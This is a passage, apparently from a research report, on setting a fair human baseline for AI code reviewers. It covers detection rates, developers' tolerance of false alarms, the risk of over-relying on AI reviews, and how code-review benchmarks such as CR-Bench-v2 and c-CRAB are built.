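Few reviewers seem to think about security in daily work. The 2021 paper cites research on Google's Chromium browser that found about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws, and the share in the Microsoft sample was about the same. The column for ordinary review is therefore probably closer to daily practice, but the experiments differ from it in other ways. The participants were volunteers who did not know the code and had no stake in it, which should lower their scores, but they read short, self-contained changes,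 which should raise them.

Paid reviewers who knew they were looking for vulnerabilities did not do well either. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation on software vulnerabilities, describes an experiment in which 30 reviewers examined a small content management system with seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven. Effectiveness was low overall and varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted it, so a senior job title is a weak reason to treat someone as an expert baseline. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a security prompt may raise the detection rate but lose some precision.

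### Reading speed, change size and type of task

A reviewer who reads too fast will miss things, but there is little good evidence on how fast is too fast. Entropic Thoughts takes a rule of thumb from the 2010 book *Making Software* that in the first hour of reviewing in a day, a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes, as long as they read less than about 50 lines every ten minutes. That allows up to 300 lines an hour, more than twice the 125 that Fagan gave for preparation. A 160-line change would take about half an hour at the faster rate and an hour and a quarter at Fagan's. The speed limit is more useful than the defect rate, since the number of defects found per minute also depends on how many the code contains.

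In the 2022 experiment, participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the private data in the error log, even after the researchers controlled for instructions and experience. Review time was not clearly related to whether they found the weak password algorithm. One plausible reason is that extra time helps a reviewer work out what the logged query contains but doesn't help one who fails to recognize MD5 on sight. The researchers did not assign review times at random, so the participants who took longer may have been more careful to begin with.

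Haste is not obviously the problem at Google. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, or roughly 40 minutes per change. This estimate is crude because it divides one median by another from a different period.

Reviewers examine large changes less closely. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the number of useful comments fell as changes grew. In their own data, the average number of comments per change rose with size but peaked at 12.5, for changes of about 1,250 lines, or about one comment per hundred lines. Changes larger than that often consisted of generated code or large deletions.

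Using a statistical model of 973 ConQAT tasks, Beller and colleagues estimated that new features went through roughly four times as many changes during review as bug fixes of the same size. Who reviewed the code had no significant effect, unlike at Lucent, where two particular inspectors made a clear difference. The two results may be compatible, since most ConQAT changes concerned maintainability and the team had worked together for years. A comparison between an AI reviewer and people can therefore be misleading if one side gets small bug fixes and the other gets large features, or if nobody records how long the people spent reading.

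### How precise human reviewers are

Human reviewers raise false alarms too. The Lucent teams had a precision of 78% with maintainability issues included and 18% without them. In the later reviews that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, about one finding in ten was a false alarm, so precision was about 90% with maintainability issues included. With only functional defects counted, it was about 20% in the company reviews and 13% in the student reviews. An evaluator who counts only functional defects for an AI reviewer but every valid remark for people makes human precision look at least four times as high as it would under the AI's standard.

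These figures may also overstate how well a lone reviewer performs, because in all three settings a group had discussed the findings first. Comments on a pull request reach the author unfiltered. Authors acted on 93% and 91% of review comments in the ConQAT samples, but only 65% in GROMACS. These response rates partly reflect local custom. An author may make a pointless change to satisfy a reviewer, or agree with the reviewer to drop a valid suggestion because it is not worth the work.

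Authors' ratings of usefulness have a different bias, against reviewers' questions. Sadowski and colleagues cite research in which authors regarded these questions as not useful, although the answers may help the reviewer understand the change. They also found that Google developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as others, and suggest that reviewers need to ask fewer questions as they get to know the code. An AI reviewer that never asks questions could score higher on usefulness than a careful human reviewer without finding more defects.

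### Noise in accept-or-reject decisions

Some evaluations compare a reviewer's verdict on a whole change with a maintainer's, instead of scoring individual findings. A March 2026 study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives an idea of how stable maintainers' verdicts are. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

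With 47 patches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Some of the disagreement is also systematic. The maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks, and a project's standards may have changed since the original decision. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% ready to merge, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches.

METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI systems' acceptance rates by 68%, so a system with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the automated tests. That result is out of date because the patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, but the 68% figure describes people and should go out of date more slowly.

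METR's maintainers did not approve all 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted, which limits what agreement with a maintainer can prove. If all 47 patches were sound and an AI reviewer approved every one, it would agree with the original decisions 100% of the time and with METR's maintainers 68% of the time, without having made a mistake. The study has no matching figure for rejections because it did not include human patches that the projects had originally turned down.

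### Which baseline to use

The baseline should be the practice that the AI reviewer would replace or join, measured on the class of defect that matters.

The baseline should be the review a team actually does, which can differ from its official policy. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code and found only two that consistently reviewed every change. If nobody would have read a change, the human detection rate for it is zero, and the AI reviewer only has to improve on the automated tests. If a team still holds formal inspections, the rates from the inspection literature apply. For a single colleague reading a pull request, the closest figures come from experiments by Braz and colleagues, which found detection rates of 52% for one ordinary bug and 3% to 65% for vulnerabilities. The experiments covered only five planted defects in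 short changes, so these rates indicate a range and cannot serve as a pass mark.

For security, the choice between the prompted and unprompted figures depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants to know what it would gain by adding an AI reviewer should compare it with its developers' usual, unprompted reviews. The company might achieve much of the same gain by telling its developers to focus on security, which takes almost no effort. A claim that the AI reviewer is better than people at finding vulnerabilities should be tested against the prompted figures, because AI reviewers are usually told what to look for.

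When an AI reviewer joins a human one, the baseline is the human reviewer alone, and the relevant measure is how many more defects the two find together. The class of defect also matters. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more low-severity issues but no additional high-severity defects, a result that would look like an improvement in a total count. Some of the extra findings may not need a language model. The university blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* quotes a study of seven open-source projects in which 38% of the defects found in review could have been detected automatically.

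Collections of bugs that human reviewers missed, such as known bugs in the Linux kernel, cannot provide a human baseline, because the original reviewers' detection rate on such a set is zero however good they were.

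## Setting a limit on false alarms and measuring how people respond

An AI reviewer that matches people's detection rate can still achieve little, because developers who see too many false alarms stop reading its comments. Companies have faced this problem for years with static analysis tools, and the limits they settled on are a good starting point for AI reviewers. Those limits are much stricter than the time wasted on false alarms seems to justify, probably largely because developers who lose trust in a tool dismiss its real findings too. Too much trust can also do harm, because people may search less carefully once they have a list of findings.

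### Limits from static analysis

In static analysis, "false positive rate" usually means the share of findings that are wrong. Some of the best-known figures come from developers at Coverity, which sells a static analysis tool. They found that a rate above 30% easily caused problems, because customers ignored the tool and real bugs got lost among the false alarms. They aimed for less than 20% in their established checks and, when they had to choose, usually preferred fewer false alarms to more bugs found. These are a vendor's rules of thumb, based on experience with customers. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, pm215 (2026) applies them to AI review of kernel patches. Another developer replies that a higher rate is acceptable for a tool with a better grasp of the code.

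In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) asked 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers what rate of false alarms they would accept, and 375 answered. Of these, 90% would accept a rate of 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. Christakis and Bird advise tool designers to aim for no more than 15% to 20%. This seems too lenient, since a rate of 15% would already exceed the limit of just over half the respondents.

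Developers' survey answers may not match their behavior. Only 9% of the respondents had ever stopped using program analysis, mainly because of a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, or the lack of a suitable tool. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When respondents ranked their problems with these tools, false alarms came third out of 15 and missed issues came second to last. But when Christakis and Bird made them choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms and 50.7% preferred more real issues. One plausible reason is that developers see every false alarm but rarely learn which bugs a tool missed.

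Some developers tolerate many more false alarms. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that when he was a student, researchers assumed nobody would use a tool with a high false positive rate. He thinks communities in some fields now accept such tools, and gives the example of an extremely expensive one that flags sound code at random but is still worth having for the bugs it catches.

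Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at a large company. Fourteen complained about the tools' output, including false alarms and the large number of warnings, and 19 said the results were hard to understand. The interviews are more useful for explaining developers' tolerance of false alarms than for measuring it. Some participants felt that false alarms would be less burdensome if the tools presented their findings better, so developers may tolerate a few more from an AI reviewer that explains its findings clearly.

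Google's company policy, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, allows up to 10% "effective false positives" from a check that comments during code review, and none from a check that stops the code from compiling. An effective false positive is a finding after which the developer took no positive action. A real fault that the developer misunderstood and ignored counts as one, but a wrong finding that led the developer to make the code more readable does not. The effective false positive rate is therefore 100% minus the response rate, so the 10% limit requires a response rate of at least 90%. OpenAI's reviewer, whose comments lead to a code change about half the time, would be far over the limit by this definition.

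One author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", according to a footnote in the article, though it seemed to suit developers and matched the cutoff at other companies. Google enforces the limit by counting clicks. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a finding, and either reviewers or authors can click "Not useful". If an analyser's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, the team that runs the system disables the analyser until its makers improve it. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, a ratio of about 5%. But these counts leave out findings that people silently ignored. The definition treats those as effective false positives, so the true rate could be much higher.

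| Setting | Share of findings that may be wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverity's customers | Trouble above 30%; target below 20% | A vendor's experience |
| Microsoft developers | 5% acceptable to 90% of them, 15% to 47%, 20% to 24% | Stated in a survey |
| Google, comments during code review | Up to 10%, counting every finding the developer did not act on | Company policy, monitored by counting clicks |
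| Google, compiler errors | None | Company policy |

None of these limits comes from an experiment that varied the number of false alarms and measured how developers reacted, but the limits are roughly similar. If every developer sees the comments by default, it is risky for more than about 20% of them to be wrong, and 10% is a reasonable target.

### Why the moment of reporting matters

Developers can respond very differently to the same findings depending on when they receive them. Facebook's static analysis tool, Infer, first ran nightly over the company's whole Android code base. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of its findings to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team thought fewer than 20% of the findings were wrong. The team then made Infer comment on proposed changes during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of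 its findings.

Facebook's developers explained that a report about other code forced them to put aside their current problem and recall a different one, and that the nightly reports often reached people who had little to do with the fault.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the nightly list covered old code while the review comments covered only newly introduced problems. Google's experience suggests that the age of the code also matters. During a company-wide effort in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings about existing code from the tool FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. In a later survey, Google developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already checked in. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes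 the difference to testing and review, which have usually removed the more serious faults by the time code is checked in.

A false-alarm limit taken from code review may therefore be too generous for a reviewer that scans old code or comments after a change has been merged. Speed matters too. Facebook wanted Infer to finish within 15 to 20 minutes, because a tool that took an hour could comment too late to affect the review. At Microsoft, 57% of the respondents preferred a slower analysis with fewer false alarms to a faster, less accurate one, but nearly three quarters would wait no more than a few minutes. An AI reviewer that spends a long time checking its own findings may become more precise, but fewer developers may read its comments.

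### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether an AI reviewer should post a comment. The expected saving should exceed the expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − verification cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost > 0

The verification cost is the time a person spends checking the comment, whether or not it is correct. The false-alarm cost is any further damage a wrong comment causes, such as an unnecessary change to the code.

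The rule implies a minimum precision. Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost saved, V the verification cost and F the false-alarm cost. The rule then becomes pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0. Moving the terms without p to the right gives p(S + F) > V + F, and therefore:

break-even precision = (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose a correct comment saves five hours, checking any comment takes a quarter of an hour, and each false alarm wastes a further quarter of an hour. The break-even precision is then 0.5 ÷ 5.25, or about 10%. If one comment in ten is correct, it saves five hours. Checking all ten takes two and a half hours, and the nine false alarms waste another two and a quarter, which leaves a gain of 15 minutes.

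The five hours is only an illustration, but it is close to Briand and colleagues' most likely figure for finding a defect in testing, which is six hours. For defects that would otherwise reach users, Wagner's cost model can be used to estimate the saving. It adds the cost of repairing the defect in the field to the cost of its effects, such as compensation to customers, and multiplies the sum by the probability that the defect ever causes a failure in use. If a defect would cost the equivalent of 50 hours' work but has a one in ten chance of causing a failure, catching it is worth five hours.

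The break-even precision depends heavily on this saving. It rises to 40% if a correct comment saves only one hour, and to 67% if it saves half an hour. At a quarter of an hour it reaches 100%, so even a reviewer that is always right saves no time overall. This is why Trębacz and colleagues warn that a correct comment about style can have negative value, such as one pointing out a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

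The formula also helps explain the disagreement on LWN. pm215 argues that a false alarm wastes the same amount of time whatever tool raised it, which is a claim about V and F. A higher limit may still make sense for a tool that takes more of the code into account if its correct findings are more valuable, because that raises S.

### Why developers want much higher precision

A break-even precision of 10% would allow 90% of comments to be wrong, while the developers' limits allow 5% to 20%. The quarter-hour time losses in the example don't explain this gap. If a correct comment saves five hours, a limit of 20% wrong is the break-even point only if each false alarm wastes nearly 19 hours on top of the 15 minutes spent checking it. If the time losses stay at a quarter of an hour, that limit is the break-even point only if a correct comment saves about 22 minutes.

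The second possibility is partly true. Many correct findings are worth little, as Google's 2009 effort showed when engineers confirmed far more problems than they fixed. The benefit may also go to someone else, because the developer spends time checking a comment, while a failure mostly affects users or the engineer on call. At Microsoft meetings about service failures, Christakis and Bird heard remarks to the effect that the software would crash and somebody would call.

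Loss of trust can explain much of the rest. The formula applies to each comment separately, but a false alarm also affects how developers treat the next comment. Coverity's developers reported that customers who distrusted the tool labelled complicated bugs as false alarms, and then trusted it even less. After a team at Google built FindBugs into code review, wrong or unhelpful findings made developers lose confidence in it. This was one of two main reasons Google dropped the integration in 2011. The other was that developers could customize the tool individually, so colleagues saw different findings.

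A developer's opinion of a tool can also be wrong. The 2010 blog post *Two models of developer response to false positive warnings* points out that developers who are unwilling to work through a complicated warning may assume it is false. It quotes Paul Anderson's remark that people who have seen many false positives are more likely to misjudge a true positive.

Programmers at Google sometimes mistook correct warnings for false alarms. One check flagged calls to a text-formatting function when a programmer passed more values than the function would use. About once a week, somebody reported that the check had miscounted. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the programmers had used others. The reports stopped after the team rewrote the warning to explain this, without changing how the check worked.

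An invented example shows how lost trust can outweigh a gain in detection. A reviewer posts ten comments, eight of them correct, and developers fix 90% of the correctly reported defects, or 7.2. Its makers then let it post ten more comments, only two of them correct. The new comments' precision of 20% is twice the break-even level, and by the formula they are worth 5.5 hours in total. But now half of all the comments are wrong. If developers therefore fix only 60% of the correctly reported defects, they fix six, down from 7.2. The extra comments increase the number of fixes only if developers still fix more than 72% of the correctly reported defects.

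The evidence that trust falls in this way consists of accounts from companies and developers. These accounts agree, but they do not show how fast people's response falls as false alarms increase. This probably differs between teams, so anyone who deploys an AI reviewer has to measure it.

### Counting the defects that developers fix

A useful measure for a deployed reviewer is its detection rate multiplied by its response rate, because a defect that the reviewer reports and the author ignores stays in the code. With this measure, a quieter reviewer can beat one that finds more. The numbers in this table are invented:

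| | Detection rate | Response rate for correct findings | Share of all defects fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reviewer | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |
| Quiet reviewer | 40% | 90% | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% |

The noisy reviewer finds 50% more defects than the quiet one, but developers fix only two thirds as many defects with it as with the quiet one. It would need a response rate of 60% to lead to the same number of fixes.

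The response rate in this calculation has to cover only correct findings. Companies usually record the rate for all findings, which is lower because it includes false alarms that authors rightly ignore. Suppose half of a reviewer's findings are false alarms, and authors ignore those but fix 80% of the real defects it reports. The recorded response rate is then 40%. If the reviewer detects 60% of all defects, multiplying the two rates gives 24%, although authors fixed 48% of the defects.

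To measure the response rate correctly, someone other than the code's author has to judge whether each finding in a random sample is correct, preferably without knowing what the author did about it. The response rate is the share of correct findings that led to a repair of the defect. Changes made only to satisfy the reviewer do not count.

The same sample shows whether the reviewer keeps to its false-alarm limit, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 15 of 100 findings are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%, so the true rate could be above 20%. If 45 of 300 are wrong, the interval runs from about 11% to 19.5%.

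### Choosing the limit

The limit on false alarms should vary by finding, because the benefit of a correct finding and the harm of a false alarm both vary. Google tolerates no false alarms from a check that blocks a developer's work but accepts some in comments that the developer can decline. An AI reviewer that can stop a merge should therefore meet a much stricter standard than one that only comments.

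The limit can be looser where a miss would be especially harmful. Facebook tolerated more false alarms about security and user privacy than about other faults, and had specialists handle some of the findings. But when Christakis and Bird asked ordinary developers whether they were more willing to deal with false alarms that were easy to recognize or those in critical code, 55% chose the easy ones. For a wide audience, making findings quick to check may therefore help as much as restricting comments to important code.

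The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on who receives the results. Trębacz and colleagues use automated checks to train models that write code, and they accept oversensitive checks there because no developer has to read the output. For the reviewer that people use, they accepted a modest loss in detection to gain precision. They call this balance "an opinionated guess" and let users change it through written instructions.

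New users need a stricter limit on false alarms. Coverity's developers noticed that people tended to reject the tool if its first few findings were wrong. If developers give up when the first three findings are all false alarms, a reviewer that is wrong 20% of the time would lose fewer than one in 100 developers, and one that is wrong 50% of the time would lose one in eight. It therefore makes sense to begin with only the most certain and serious findings, and to add others as long as developers respond to correct findings as often as before.

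### When people rely on the reviewer too much

Once developers trust an AI reviewer, they may leave the searching to it. People and the reviewer together then catch:

detection rate × response rate + (1 − detection rate) × share of the remaining defects that people find themselves

The formula assumes that people do not rediscover a defect after dismissing the reviewer's comment about it. False alarms reduce the first term by lowering the response rate, while over-reliance reduces the second. Suppose that people working alone would find 50% of the defects. If they also find half of the defects missed by the quiet reviewer in the invented example, the total is 36% + 30% = 66%. If they find only a tenth of the missed defects, the total is 36% + 6% = 42%, which is less than they would find without the reviewer.

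#### An experiment with professional developers

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied how an AI review affects the people who read it. They recruited 29 developers, 28 of them professionals, and planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Most were maintainability issues. Functional defects made up 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python ones.

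Some reviews started from scratch. Others started from a review written by GPT-4, whose comments the developers could keep, edit or delete. A third group started from a complete review that listed exactly the planted issues. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but told the developers they were generated automatically. The analysis covered 24 reviews in each condition.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
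|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

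Developers who started from a GPT-4 review wrote longer final reviews but did not find more of the planted issues. The issues GPT-4 added were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated their severity at 1.6 on average, on a scale of 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review also took longer on average, but the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

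The GPT-4 reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers who used them added little. If they kept every planted issue GPT-4 had listed, they found only about one in seven of those it had missed. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median.

One explanation is over-reliance. Developers who had a GPT-4 review tended to concentrate on the lines it mentioned, and together they commented on 23% fewer different lines than those who had no AI review. Another explanation is correlated misses. If GPT-4 mainly found issues that people would have found anyway, the combined result would be about 50% even if people searched as hard as ever. The narrower spread of lines supports the first explanation, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

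The finding of no improvement is also imprecise. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, a GPT-4 review left the odds of finding a planted issue almost exactly unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to twice the odds without the review. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

GPT-4 is far behind current models, which would probably list more of the planted issues. The complete reviews, which listed all of them, give some idea of the effect. Developers kept everything on the list, so the detection rate rose to 100%, but they still saved no time. Because these reviews never left out a planted issue, they cannot show whether people would notice a serious defect that an otherwise excellent review had missed. This matters most when people have learned to trust the reviewer.

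Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without comments from an earlier reviewer. The comments helped participants find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked, so existing comments do not always narrow a reviewer's attention.

#### A later experiment with requirements

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, August 2026) reports a related experiment in which 34 undergraduates inspected written requirements for two video games rather than code. They looked for nine kinds of problem, such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers, in two documents that contained 21 and 19 problems. Half the students used ChatGPT in the first session and worked without it a week later, and the other half did the reverse.

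Students who used ChatGPT had F1 scores about 8% lower on average than students who didn't. Both groups took about the same time and were about equally good at judging which of the problems they had found were harmful. The 95% credibility intervals for the two F1 averages overlap, so the drop is less certain than the paper's description of a negative effect suggests.

Broccia and colleagues also found that students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between the sessions, compared with 6% to 7% for those who began with it. They suggest that early reliance on the tool slows learning. But two groups and two sessions give only four averages, too few to separate an effect of ChatGPT from a difference in how much the groups learned. The two results therefore depend on assumptions in the statistical model and should not count as independent evidence.

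The study is a reason for caution about novices, since it found lower scores where the earlier experiment found no change. It is weaker evidence about experienced code reviewers using current tools, because its participants were students using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in May 2025. The students chose what to ask and how often.

#### Showing the AI review at the right time

Both research groups recommend that people inspect the material themselves before they see the AI's findings. This keeps the findings from influencing their search but gives up the chance to save time, and neither group tested the recommendation. It can be combined with early reporting, which got the best response at Facebook. The person who wrote the change, and has to make the repairs, can see the AI's comments immediately, while the human reviewer sees them only after submitting their own.

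A review without comments needs the same precaution. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. One of the 12 GPT-4 reviews in the 2024 experiment was clean, although the program contained four planted issues. A team can test its human reviewers by giving them changes with known defects that the AI missed and showing the AI's review to a randomly chosen half of them. If those who see it find fewer of the defects, the difference measures how much relying on it reduces detection.

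## Building a test set of known defects

To measure a detection rate, an evaluator needs code with known defects, and the result depends heavily on how those defects became known. In one study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had an F1 score of 85% on one set of code changes and 7% on another with the same prompt. The four main ways to establish ground truth are to plant defects, trace them back from later fixes, collect issues that human reviewers raised, or count the comments that developers acted on.

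### Four sources of ground truth

#### Planted defects

An evaluator who plants a defect knows exactly what it is and where it is. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) wrote 13 rules that insert common mistakes into short pieces of code, for example by removing a null check or using the wrong comparison operator. They made 100 test changes this way, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its 85% on them. But the median change was only five lines long and contained one well-known type of mistake, so the score mainly shows that the model recognizes textbook errors in small snippets.

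Evaluators can also have a language model invent the defects. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, reports that the vendor Qodo used a model to insert violations and bugs into 100 real pull requests. Jai objects that there is no evidence these bugs are as varied or subtle as real ones. Models may also tend to insert mistakes that other models easily notice.

Planting defects is still the most practical way to get kinds that are too rare to collect, such as particular vulnerabilities. It also works for testing people, as in the experiments by Braz and colleagues, because nobody can have seen a planted defect before.

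#### Defects traced back from later fixes

When developers fix a bug, the version history can show which earlier change introduced it. That earlier change becomes a test item with a real defect. One test of AI review for the Linux kernel uses 1,000 fixed bugs. Such a set leaves out defects nobody has noticed yet and contains only defects that got past whatever review the project had.

The labels can be badly wrong if the evaluator takes a shortcut. Kumar and colleagues also collected 50 bug-fixing pull requests from open-source projects and treated every place where the fix removed or changed code as a defect. This is the set on which Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7%. They conclude that tests with planted defects overestimate ability by an order of magnitude, but acknowledge that some labels may mark refactoring rather than defects. The models also appear to have reviewed the fixes themselves,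 and a good reviewer may have nothing to report about a change that removes a defect.

The same model scored 36% on Martian's *code review benchmark*, which has 50 real pull requests and a human-curated list of issues. Real code is therefore harder than the planted examples, but much of the drop to 7% probably comes from poor labels.

#### Issues raised by human reviewers

Open-source projects have published large numbers of review comments, which show what maintainers care about. But most of these comments concern maintainability, and a test set built from them would omit the defects that reviewers missed, so an AI reviewer would get no credit for finding them.

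#### Comments that developers acted on

Martian also runs an online benchmark that continuously samples new pull requests from GitHub and records which AI comments developers act on. According to CodeAnt AI, a vendor, a tool's "precision" is 52% if developers act on 52 of its 100 comments. This is a response rate, so it does not show whether the comments are correct or which defects everyone missed.

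The main attraction is the amount of data. CodeRabbit reports that Martian measured CodeRabbit's reviews across nearly 300,000 pull requests. But as Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* points out, each tool reviews different projects. A tool can therefore rank higher because its users accept suggestions more readily.

### How CR-Bench-v2 traces a defect to its pull request

CR-Bench-v2, from November 2026, is the most carefully documented benchmark of traced defects. Pereira and colleagues started with SWE-Bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with the patch that fixed it. They also processed SWE-Bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. They put each problem through three steps.

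The first step was a detectability filter, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read the problem description and the patch and decided whether more careful review could have prevented the problem. The prompt defines a problem as preventable if the patch repairs faulty behavior that an earlier change introduced, even if a reviewer could not have recognized the fault from that earlier change. Some defects in the benchmark may therefore have been impossible to spot at the time, so even a perfect reviewer might score below 100%.

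The researchers then traced the lines that the patch modified. The command `git blame` shows which commit last touched each line, and GitHub's records show which pull request that commit belonged to. This can identify the wrong pull request if the last commit only reformatted the line. According to the first version, *CR-Bench*, the tracing starts from the lines that the patch removed. A patch that only adds code, such as a missing check, has no such lines, so defects of omission are probably under-represented.

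Finally, the researchers kept a problem only if its lines traced back to exactly one pull request. This gives each defect a clear origin, but it excludes defects that arose from several changes together, which may be especially hard to find in review.

These steps left 584 defects from the full collection and 174 from the verified one. The 174 come from 11 projects, with 63 from the web framework Django. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of each defect and wrote a short description of it to serve as the reference comment.

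#### Results

Pereira and colleagues tested four models on the 174 verified defects. Each model reviewed the diff once in a single pass and once with a chance to criticize and revise its review. Neither setup let the model run code or use tools. The researchers also tested Gemini Code Assist, whose underlying model Google does not disclose. Three other language models judged every comment, and the table gives the average of their results.

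| Reviewer | Known defects found, single pass | Known defects found, with revision | Useful comments, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist (own setup) | 8.1% | not tested | 78.0% (without revision) |

The best reviewers found about a third of the known defects. Sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, so GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini effectively tied. Both did better on high-severity defects. With revision, GPT-5.2 found 46% of those and 27% of the medium-severity ones, and GPT-5-mini's results were similar.

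Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide which changes to merge. The results are a good reason not to rely on these reviewers alone, but they do not show that people would have done better, because all these defects had already got into the code under the projects' usual practices.

### Benchmarks built from reviewers' comments

Several other benchmarks use human comments as ground truth. Their scores cannot be compared because the benchmarks differ in what the AI could see and what counted as a match.

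Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests with substantive human comments and tested eight models on 100 of them. The models detected 15% to 31% of the issues people had flagged according to the abstract, but 21% to 31% according to the results table. The prompts held only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the software left out whole files that did not fit. The average pull request in the collection added 218 lines, which at ten tokens a line would fill the smallest prompt. Some of the missed issues were probably in code the model never received.

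In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, c-CRAB, of automated tests, starting from 1,313 human review comments. GPT-5.2 selected the comments that raised a checkable issue and wrote a test for each. Each test had to fail on the original code and pass on the corrected version. To score an AI reviewer, a separate coding agent revises the code according to the reviewer's comments, and the benchmark then runs the tests on the revised code. The final set has 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

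A test gives the same result every time, but it can be too narrow. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a text field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited type. Claude Code warned about the same limit but suggested raising it, and failed because the test checked for the name of the unlimited type. Of the 234 tests, 82% inspect the code's text or structure in this way. On the 42 tests that run the code, three of the four tools each passed 38%, compared with overall pass rates of 20% to 32%.

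*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 pull requests in which reviewers had asked for changes and 500 in which they had not. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds MCR-Bench from 2,269 reviews that went through at least two rounds. Models tested on MCR-Bench also receive the discussion so far and have to report earlier issues and whether the author has resolved them, so they can get some issues right by reading the discussion. About 65% of the "defects" in MCR-Bench are maintainability issues, which concern documentation, style, structure or missing tests.

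| Benchmark | Reviewer | Share of listed issues found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PRBench | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | not comparable |
| SWE-PRBench | GPT-4o | 22% | not comparable |
| c-CRAB | Claude Code, model not named | 32% | not measured |
| c-CRAB | Codex, model not named | 20% | not measured |
| SWR-Bench | GPT-5 | 36% | 15% |
| MCR-Bench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 58% |
| MCR-Bench | GPT-5.2 | 56% | 62% |
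| Martian, offline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Martian, offline | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 35% |

The Martian scores come from Kumar and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the larger and more expensive model, but it made half as many comments as Claude Haiku 4.5. A low detection rate can therefore mean that a model has a high threshold for commenting, and different instructions might change the ranking.

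The type of issue matters as much as the model. In SWR-Bench, GPT-5 found 65% of the functional issues, compared with 36% of all issues. The 65% figure is more relevant to catching defects, although precision on functional issues was only 15%.

### Why a low score does not show that AI is below human level

Zhang and colleagues wrote their tests from human reviewers' comments and kept only the tests that the coding agent passed when it followed those comments. The human reviewers were therefore certain to score 100%, so their score does not measure how well people review. The paper nevertheless lists it in the same table as the AI tools' scores and describes a clear gap between them.

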